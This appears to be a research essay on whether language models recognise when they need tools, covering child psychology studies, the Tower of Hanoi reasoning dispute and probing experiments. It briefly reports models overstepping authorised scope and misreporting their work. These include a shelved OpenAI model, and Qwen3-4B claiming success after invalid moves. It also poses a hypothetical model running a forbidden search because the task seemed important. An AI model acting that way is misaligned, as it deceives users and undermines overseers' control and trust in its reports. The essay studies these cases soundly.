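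Wang and colleagues say their claim fits best where the main concern is the growth of an agent's intelligence, rather than control or speed. Read that way, it is advice about training and conflicts much less with a rule for serving a user who wants the right product. It is also only a standard. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) points out that the framework includes no mechanism for correcting an agent that decides badly. The framework's emphasis on unnecessary calls is typical of the field. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) finds that recent studies have mostly targeted overuse, although benchmarks such as the one in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) now test for underuse too.

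### Children who don't use what they know

In 1966 the developmental psychologists Flavell, Beach and Chinsky studied a very similar failure by testing 60 American children on their memory for pictures. An experimenter pointed to several pictures in turn, one every two seconds, and the child then had to point to them in the same order, sometimes after a 15-second delay. Repeating the names to oneself helps, but nobody suggested it, and the children never had to speak. During the delay they wore a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an experimenter who had practised lip-reading watched their mouths. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, by Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), reports that in the original study 90% of the five-year-olds never said a name, compared with 40% of the seven-year-olds and 15% of the ten-year-olds.

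Flavell and colleagues took this as evidence of a *production deficiency*, in which a child could use a helpful strategy but doesn't produce it. The alternative is a *mediation deficiency*, in which the strategy wouldn't help the child even if they used it. *Learning, Remembering, and Understanding* (Brown, Bransford and colleagues, 1982) explains that researchers can tell the two apart by teaching the strategy and testing again. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell extended the work in 1967 with 89 children in Minnesota, and many later studies followed the same plan. Children who hadn't rehearsed improved greatly once someone told them to rehearse. Older students performed much like the younger children when experimenters stopped them from rehearsing.

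Prompting can greatly improve children's recall. Brown and colleagues describe an experiment in which children of about seven learned 21 pairs of words, such as "soap" and "jacket". Those who only repeated the words got an average of 2.0 pairs right, compared with 14.4 for those who answered questions such as why the soap was hiding in the jacket. How much prompting children need also varies with age. *Production Deficiency of Nonverbal Mediators in Young Children* (1968) compared 40 kindergarteners with 40 first graders on a memory task that didn't involve words, and the kindergarteners needed stronger suggestions before they used the available aid.

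The original figures for five-year-olds have not held up well. When Elliott and colleagues repeated the 1966 study in 17 laboratories with 977 children, only 24% of the five-year-olds never spoke. They had 16 trials instead of six, which gave them more chances to speak at least once, but this can't explain the whole difference. About 40% of them spoke on at least half of the trials, compared with 5% in 1966. Older children still used the strategy more, but the pattern is much weaker at age five than the 1966 result suggests.

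Effort may explain part of it. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the results of 934 of these children and found that, from ages five to seven, the time a child took to name a picture predicted whether they used names spontaneously. Naming may not be worth the trouble for a child who finds it slow and effortful. The finding is only a correlation. Effort is also a weak excuse for Model C, since one line of Python is little work for a model that writes programs.

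Model C otherwise fits the description of a production deficiency well. Psychologists don't conclude that a child with this deficiency can't rehearse. *Cognitive Strategies* (Pressley, Borkowski and Schneider, 1987) treats knowing how, when and where to use a strategy as a separate component of skill, which people can learn from a teacher or by monitoring their own results. Model C lacks this component, and the argument's conclusion that it "lacks a capability" is true only in that sense.

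### Adults who use too much help

Psychologists have measured how well adults make this choice. In 2016, Risko and Gilbert introduced a standard definition of *cognitive offloading*: using physical action to reduce what a task demands of the mind. Examples include writing a shopping list and tilting one's head to read a rotated sign.

In the main experiment on the subject, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles briefly appear in another colour, which means that the participant must later drag them to a different side. Participants can remember this, or they can set a reminder by moving the circle next to the correct side straight away. A correct response from memory earns 10 points, and one with reminders earns fewer, with the number changing from trial to trial. On some trials the computer dictates the method, which shows how accurate each person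 is with each one. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, calculate the number of points at which a person should be indifferent between the two methods as

10 × (accuracy from memory) ÷ (accuracy with reminders).

This is the same comparison as in the rule for tools, except that the cost takes the form of a smaller reward.

Ngai and Gilbert tested 164 people. Without training, participants averaged 65.1% accuracy from memory and 97.0% with reminders. They should have chosen reminders only when offered at least about 6.7 points per circle, but they switched at about 5.1. At 6 points, a typical participant would choose reminders and earn about 5.8 points per circle, when memory would have earned 6.5. The untrained group was also underconfident, predicting only 47.2% accuracy from memory. The trained group made five predictions during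 practice and saw their actual accuracy after each one. Their excess use of reminders was about half as large, at 0.81 points instead of 1.60. A second experiment with 416 people had a similar result, and making predictions without feedback didn't help.

Better self-knowledge doesn't always change behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, feedback made people's estimates more accurate but didn't change their use of reminders. One likely reason is that people dislike mental effort. Gilbert and colleagues describe a group that set too many reminders despite being overconfident about its memory, so underconfidence can't explain the excess. They also describe a study in which people set fewer excess reminders when they were paid for performance. Habit matters too, since people who had been forced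 to use one method in an experiment tended to stay with it when they were free to choose.

If healthy adults don't meet the ideal, it is too strict to call a model incapable because it sometimes chooses the wrong method. A reasonable minimum is that a model calls tools more often as its unaided answers become less reliable. Model C fails this standard, but adults meet the equivalent one. They set many more reminders when they have three things to remember than when they have one. In a study by Boldt and Gilbert, people who had to think of using reminders themselves used them less than people who had received instructions, but in both groups, less confident people used them more.

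### Permission

A tool can be off limits even when it would raise the chance of success and use almost no resources. A model reviewing a confidential contract might do better if it pasted a clause into a public search engine. Under the decision rule, the model should run the search, even though the client hasn't agreed to it. Adding a large penalty to *c* for unauthorised calls wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a large enough *V* would outweigh any fixed penalty, so a model that considered its task important enough would go ahead. It is safer to remove forbidden actions first and apply the rule to the rest.

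On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. The case shows that a developer can hold back a more independent model partly because it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. It doesn't show whether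 a general readiness to use tools was the cause, because the reports don't describe the tests in detail or say how often the model overstepped.

Users rarely list everything that a model may do, so the model often has to infer what is allowed. If a developer has connected a calculator, it is fair to assume that the model may use it for any sum. The same assumption would be reckless for a tool that sends emails, deletes files or spends money, because one wrong call may be impossible to undo. In such cases the model can ask a human to decide, an option that Liu and colleagues include. Asking also takes up the user's time, though, and a user who has to approve every multiplication is no better off than one who has to tell the model to use Python.

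## Did the Tower of Hanoi failures show a limit of reasoning or a limit of the test?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that leading models solved small towers but failed completely on taller ones. Critics replied that the same models could write a program to solve a tower of any height, but that the test gave them no way to run it.

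The method fits in a few lines. To move *n* disks, move the smaller *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. In Python:

```python
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
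```

Each extra disk means solving the smaller puzzle twice and making one more move, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. A program that generates these moves stays the same length however many disks there are.

A model might therefore be able to state the method but not write out every move correctly as text. Whether it would choose to write a program, if it could run one, is a separate question. Both sides in the dispute often used evidence about one of these abilities to argue about another.

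### What the Apple team tested

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, including the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

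The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole answer, but the solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

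On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles but failed at nine.

Two other findings attracted as much attention. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but close to the collapse they began to write shorter ones, even with most of their token budget left. The team also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but this barely helped. The team concluded that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

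### Long lists and small errors

Some critics thought the models failed only because they ran out of output tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. A longer list of moves is also more likely to contain an error. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ.

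| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list at 99.99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 99% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 90% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 66% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 4% | Almost 0% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens only leaves room for answers to puzzles with up to 12 disks, so a failure at 15 disks is no evidence about reasoning. The first version of the Apple paper went up to 20 disks, which need more than a million moves, and the revised version leaves out everything above 12.

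But the collapse comes long before the token limit. An eight-disk list of moves uses about 4% of the available tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move only 40 or 50 moves into it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point about eight disks in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen also concedes in the comment that the models failed well before they ran out of tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, wrongly place the reported collapse at around 13 disks, where the token limit would explain it.

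Small errors on individual moves could explain the collapse at eight disks, but an accuracy of 99.99% per move is far too high to produce it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move, since 0.993^255 is about 0.17. If the error rate stayed the same at every size, each extra disk would roughly square the chance of success, because it doubles the number of moves. R1 would then solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk ones, and at 3% it could easily fail all 25 attempts.

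Claude 3.7 doesn't fit this pattern, because its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing less than 80% accuracy at seven disks and almost none at eight. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so with a fixed error rate, even 60% accuracy at seven would predict about 36% at eight. Claude also got through more than 100 moves of a 10-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks.

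Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable next token. It then failed at eight disks instead of nine. Random token choices therefore probably did not cause the collapse, although a model can make mistakes at a steady rate without randomness.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

The critics were right about some of the River Crossing puzzles. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the first version of Apple's paper counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen's comment pointed this out, as did Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. The revised paper drops these cases but responds that the models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

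The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described the comment on Apple's paper as a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire". One early version assumed that a model had to reprint its whole list after every move, which put the token limit at six or seven disks, suspiciously close to the point where performance collapsed. Lawsen withdrew that assumption. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus uses the joke to argue that Apple's conclusion still stands. But the river crossings that the comment identified as impossible cannot be solved, even if the comment was a joke.

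Chan also found that the models seemed to do much better with three pairs when the prompt used the puzzle's familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer without reaching it in their chain of thought. This suggests that they had memorised a solution, and Chan, who is otherwise critical of Apple's paper, calls it the best argument in the paper's favour.

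### Stating the method

The models could almost certainly state the method for the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. The comment reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen 3 five times per condition. When the models had to list the moves directly, all four scored 0 out of 5 at 9, 11 and 13 disks. When the prompt asked for Python code and an interpreter ran it, all four scored 5 out of 5 at each size. The harness took the interpreter's output as the answer, so the models never had to write the list themselves.

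Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. For this puzzle at least, a model can write a correct program even when it can't reliably carry out the steps itself.

Marcus and the Apple team object that the program is widely available online, so a model could reproduce it without understanding the puzzle. They compare the test to a calculus exam, where software can do the integrals but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands them. The objection is reasonable, but a memorised program is much more useful than a memorised answer because it gives the right moves for towers whose solutions the model has never seen. A model that can recall and run the program can therefore solve the puzzle with a tool. But we can't infer that it would write a correct program for an unfamiliar puzzle, which is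 what worries Marcus.

Song and colleagues' other results give some support to that worry. With Python, DeepSeek-R1 solved Blocks World 5 times out of 5 at every size they tested, but DeepSeek-V3 solved it only 1 time out of 5 at every size. We would expect this pattern if each program worked either for all sizes or for none, and the only hard part was writing the right program. On Checker Jumping, all four models scored zero even with Python.

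The Checker Jumping result needs caution because, in the same tests, R1 was recorded as solving river crossings that have no solution, with seven or more pairs and the original boat. There was an error in the set-up or the checking, and it may have affected Checker Jumping too.

Khan and colleagues describe a case that looks less like recall. They gave GPT-4o and o4-mini access to Python and asked them to solve a river crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large for a program that tries every possibility. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but faulty strategy, ran it and presented the invalid result. o4-mini also started with a faulty strategy, but it caught the error when it simulated the strategy, and switched to one that worked. Khan and colleagues report only one conversation with each model, so this doesn't show how often either model would behave this way.

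### Carrying it out by hand

Apple's evidence is much stronger on whether the models could carry out the method themselves. When they were given the algorithm, the models no longer had to find one, so any remaining failure had to come from following it. Chan argues that supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it and found it hard to execute hundreds of steps. That is a fair criticism of calling the result surprising, but Chan and Apple agree about where the difficulty lies.

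Shojaee and colleagues repeated the finding with Checker Jumping to show that it wasn't peculiar to a famous puzzle. This comparison is less convincing because the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it by hand can take far more steps than the solution contains. Their algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi gives the next move directly.

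Song and colleagues had the models write pseudocode and trace it themselves, without an interpreter. With nine or more disks, all four scored 0 out of 5, compared with 5 out of 5 when they could run Python. A scratchpad, which let the models note the disks' positions and spread the answer over up to five turns, didn't help at those sizes either. If the length of a single answer had been the main problem, the scratchpad should have helped.

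The most direct attempt to make the task easier to do by hand came in October 2025, when Su, Marques and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*). After each call, the model saw the new positions and its earlier moves, and the environment blocked illegal moves. The model no longer had to keep track of the disks or produce a long list of moves in one go.

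Performance still collapsed with fewer disks than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the moves they had made from there. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices moved further from both the best moves and random ones, so they were following an incorrect pattern.

This is evidence against blaming the failures on the form of the answer. A simple rule would have worked: on every other turn, move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and on the turns in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Su and colleagues suggest that models may do better in one pass because they can reproduce a memorised solution. Their evidence is limited, though, because they tested only two models on one puzzle, with a single run each and apparently without extended thinking.

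These models were poor at executing long procedures without tools, and Marcus thinks this matters a great deal. He accepts that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that we built computers to do this kind of work better than people. A model that succeeds with six disks and fails with eight is also hard to trust, because its success on small problems gives the false impression that it has learned the general method. If a model needs a conventional program to be reliable, Marcus takes that as support for combining neural networks with symbolic software, which he has long recommended.

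Chan agrees that no model of the time could write out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, but denies that this shows an inability to reason. Chan couldn't write out even 1,023 moves without an error, and would write a script instead. Chan thinks we should judge a model together with its code interpreter, since chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with one.

Neither Marcus nor Chan denies that models of this kind can solve the puzzle with code, at least some of the time. They disagree mainly about whether the credit belongs to the program, as Marcus argues, or to the combined system, as Chan does, and further tests of the Tower of Hanoi would not settle that.

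Apple also made a bigger claim when it suggested a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and later results count against it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards. A model evidently doesn't need to execute hundreds of steps flawlessly by hand to solve very hard mathematical problems. Quanta also describes later research in which models did well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts, so there is still reason to ask how they reach their answers.

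### Choosing to write a program

Apple's tests can't show whether the models would have chosen to write a program, because the team deliberately left out tools so it could study reasoning separately. The team did write that AI systems should understand when and how to use tools.

The drop in reasoning effort may be a sign that the models recognised their limits. When Chan repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to complete by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then printed a wrong list of moves without working through them. In the chatbot app, Claude Opus 4 often refused to attempt the puzzle by hand, and in one reply it called a 10-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Chan reads these responses as good judgement by models that recognise their limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also interprets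 the drop as a sign that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

Chan's transcripts are better evidence of recognition than the token counts, which would look the same if a model had given up or lost track. But the transcripts explain only part of Apple's result. Claude was already failing at eight disks, and Chan saw this behaviour starting at nine. The drop was steepest in o3-mini, and outsiders can't check whether it had the same cause because OpenAI doesn't let them read the model's chain of thought.

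Claude 3.7's response also looks more like a knowing-doing gap than good judgement. The model described the list of moves as impractical to work out, then printed one anyway. Refusing or offering the algorithm instead would have been reasonable, although the model had few good options without an interpreter.

Other models reacted differently to the same kind of difficulty. Without tools, o4-mini repeatedly told Khan and colleagues that river crossings it had failed to solve were "logically impossible", although they had solutions. It had noticed the failure but attributed it to the puzzle. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows the small model Qwen3-4B attempting seven disks. At move 23 it broke the rules by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued making invalid moves until move 63, about halfway through the 127 it needed, and then reported that all the disks had reached the target peg. Nothing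 in its answer suggests that it had noticed a problem.

None of the replies properly tested whether a model would turn to a program without being told. Lawsen asked for code, as did Song and colleagues. The tool that Su and colleagues provided could only move one disk at a time. Khan and colleagues gave their models Python but don't report whether the prompts told them to use it.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mixed. One reader commented under Marcus's article that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced both a correct eight-disk solution and code. The reader's prompt, printed in full, doesn't mention code. The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes another puzzle, in which the task was to find the shortest series of moves. Claude wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution, but only after the user asked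 what method would suit such a problem. According to the essay, models can often identify the right method when asked but otherwise fail to apply it.

Researchers could easily run a better experiment by giving a model Apple's puzzle with an interpreter among its tools, saying nothing about code, and varying the number of disks from 3 to 12. The model should be able to submit its answer as a file, because otherwise it would have to copy about 10,000 tokens of interpreter output to answer a 10-disk puzzle. A model that recognised its limits and acted on them might write out the seven moves for three disks itself, but it would use the interpreter well before its own lists became unreliable.

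## Do models know when they need a tool, and do they act on it?

The dispute over Apple's paper did not settle whether a model would use a tool unprompted. Other researchers have tested this directly, mostly with arithmetic and factual questions. The best of these studies measure how often each model fails without the tool, and some also look inside the model for signs that it detects the difficulty.

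### Weaker models that beat GPT-4o

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter in 2024, it made mistakes on mid-sized multiplication problems because it answered them in text instead of running code. Two weaker OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, got every product right because they switched to code as soon as the problems became slightly hard, and a one-line multiplication program is hard to get wrong.

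The same thing happened in Game 24, a puzzle about combining numbers such as 1, 4, 6 and 12 to make 24. GPT-4o always answered in text, while the two weaker models mostly wrote code and did much better. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o-mini, although both used the interpreter. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through possible equations, while GPT-4o-mini guessed an equation and used Python only to check it.

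This helps explain why telling the models to use code didn't reliably help. When the prompt began "Use code to answer the following question", they always used code, but on Game 24 they did no better, and sometimes worse, than when told to use text. Their programs often just worked through guesses, as a person might on paper. They succeeded more often when they chose code themselves, although they may have chosen it on different puzzles.

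These models are now old, and the success of the weaker ones is not evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that habitually writes code will get long multiplications right whether or not it can tell which ones it would have got wrong without code. To judge a model's choices, we need to know what it can do without the tool.

### Measuring need for each model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured separately for each model whether a question required a tool. Earlier studies had mostly used labels from people or a strong model, and had applied the same label to every model. Cheng and colleagues put each question to a model ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. They counted the tool as necessary unless the model was right all ten times.

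They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. A model can call a tool it needs, fail to call a tool it needs (underuse), call a tool it doesn't need (overuse), or not call a tool it doesn't need. The *mismatch* is the share of all questions that led to underuse or overuse.

The team tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to long chains of mixed operations, and on 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. On arithmetic, the lowest mismatch was 26.5% and the highest was 54.0%. On the factual questions, all four models fell between 30.8% and 41.8%. The table gives the arithmetic results. Its last two columns, worked out from the published counts, give the share of problems on which the model called the calculator.

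| Model | Underuse | Overuse | Mismatch | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 25% | 31% |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, and the Llama models mostly underused it. These habits are not fixed, since Qwen3-8B underused the search tool more than it overused it on the factual questions. On arithmetic, three of the models called the calculator more often when they needed it. Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite, calling it less often on the problems it got wrong than on the ones it could do.

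The ten-run test is strict. A model that is right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing it, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A model with a success rate of about 93% has an even chance of passing. That is also the threshold in the earlier worked example, where each call took away a twentieth of the value of a right answer. The test therefore suits a calculator, which takes little time or money to call. For a slow or expensive tool, it would count some sensible direct answers as underuse. With five runs instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing the calculator fell from 32.0% to 26.2%.

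The test also doesn't measure whether the tool would have helped. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure this separately, as the difference between a model's scores with and without the tool. They asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, with and without web search. Searching improved the factual accuracy score in 44% of cases where the unaided answer had scored low or middling, and lowered it in 32% of cases where the unaided answer had scored high. Skipping a search labelled "necessary" may therefore not make the answer any worse.

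Measured rates of tool use also depend heavily on the test. Llama-3.2-3B used search on all 500 questions Wu and colleagues asked about these subjects, but on only about 20% of the TruthfulQA questions. The two teams used different questions and instructions, so neither figure is the model's general rate of tool use.

### Looking for the decision inside the model

To find out whether the models detected their need for a tool, Cheng and colleagues used *probes*. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from this list, without changing the model. It computes

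σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the hidden state, **w** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The team trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool (the necessity probe) and another to predict whether it would call the tool (the action probe). They tested both on held-out questions, using a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The necessity probe scored above 0.4 in many layers of most models on arithmetic, but in far fewer layers on TruthfulQA. The action probe scored above 0.4 in almost all layers on both sets of questions.

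A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state in the necessity probe's direction raises the predicted need for a tool, and moving it in the action probe's direction raises the predicted chance of a call. If a model called tools because it detected a need, we might expect the two directions to be similar. They are partly similar in some middle layers, but they are nearly at right angles, or *orthogonal*, in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model determines how its response will begin.

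As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the necessity probe reads the first while the action probe reads the second. In the state (3, −2), the model needs a tool but isn't going to call one. Changing the state to (10, −2) makes the need much clearer but makes the model no more likely to call one.

Cheng and colleagues then traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the mismatches looked like a knowing-doing gap, in which the necessity probe was right but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty doesn't explain the gap. The team also found nearly orthogonal directions in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

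The right angles are weaker evidence than they may seem. The models' behaviour had already shown that needing a tool and calling one were almost unrelated. On arithmetic, the correlation between them ranges from −0.07 to 0.22, calculated from the published counts. Probes trained to predict two nearly unrelated things will tend to point in different directions, whatever happens inside the model. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to right angles.

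The causal evidence is better, but it covers only the action probe. Pushing hidden states in that probe's direction reversed between 94.5% and 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic. The team didn't test the necessity probe this way, arguing that a model's output doesn't show whether it represents a tool as necessary. The test would still have been useful, because checking for changes in the model's tool calls would show whether it uses the signal.

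### Letting a probe make the choice

Cheng and colleagues also used the necessity probe, instead of the model's own decision, to determine when the model called a tool. They forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut the mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement was smaller on new TruthfulQA questions, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

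The Qwen3-8B result on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks. The model needed the calculator on only about 14% of the problems, so never calling it would have reduced the mismatch to about 14% without using any information about the question. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it needed the calculator on about 41% of the problems, so no fixed rule would have come close to a 14.8% mismatch. These figures measure how often the models decided correctly whether to use the calculator, so they don't show how much more accurate the answers became.

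*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports accuracy as well as calls. Its benchmark, When2Tool, covers three reasons for needing a tool:

- **The calculation is too large.** An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one is a sum with numbers in the trillions.
- **The model doesn't know the fact.** An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks about something invented for the test.
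- **The procedure has too many steps to follow reliably.** An easy task is to predict the output of `print(2+3)`, and a hard one is to trace a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

The team tested six open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 2,250 such tasks. By default the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks.

Discouraging tool calls in the prompt can suppress useful ones too. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls instead of 2,211, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Telling it to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference. With the "sparingly" prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made about a fifth fewer calls and its accuracy rose slightly. It had been making nearly two calls per task, so more of its calls were probably unnecessary.

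Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks but badly hurt the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

The team then trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks, labelled by whether the model failed without tools. The six probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

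To use the probe, the team began the model's response with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model then continued the response and could change course. With this method, Qwen3-14B made 1,227 calls and got 92.4% of the tasks right. It made about 200 more calls than with the "sparingly" prompt, but its accuracy was 15 percentage points higher. On average, the six models made 38% fewer calls than by default and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost much more, falling from 79.5% to 69.7%.

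The method also cut searches by up to 56% on existing sets of factual questions. The largest cut was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where simply telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches by 53%. Accuracy was 36.0% with that instruction and 39.2% with the probe, a difference of eight questions out of 250.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

These probes show that models know their limits only in the weak sense that something inside a model separates the questions it will get wrong from the ones it will get right. The probes could be picking up how hard the question is. Long sums are difficult for every model, and their length is visible in the question. A classifier that counted digits, with no access to the model, would also predict many of its failures, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model knew its limits.

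The weaker results on factual questions fit this explanation. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the wording of a factual question gives little sign of how obscure the answer is. In Llama-3.1-70B, their necessity probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions they tested for arithmetic, but at only 40% for TruthfulQA. Earlier probing studies reported an almost clean separation between questions that need a tool and questions that don't, but they mostly used questions for which the need was obvious, such as a request for today's weather. The When2Tool probe also did worse when applied to ordinary factual questions without retraining, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. That is still well above guessing, so the probe probably isn't just measuring the length of a calculation.

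In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the probes still worked within each difficulty level, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.96. However, each level mixes 15 types of task, so a probe could do well by learning which types the model usually fails. The team also trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and used it to steer Qwen3-4B. At about the same number of tool calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the one trained on the model's own failures. Training on the model's own failures therefore seems to help a little, though the difficulty probe had fewer training examples. The team says it hasn't shown that its probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

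A more direct test would check whether Qwen's hidden states predict Qwen's own failures better than they predict Llama's. If they do, at least part of the signal is specific to Qwen. If they predict both equally well, the signal is about the question.

A model can recognise that a task is hard without knowing whether it can do the task unaided. This matters near the limit of the model's ability. GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly in a single step, while GPT-5.2 usually fails, so neither model can tell from the difficulty of the product whether it needs help. For many purposes the distinction doesn't matter, because a model that calls a calculator for every long sum will do well whether or not it needed the calculator.

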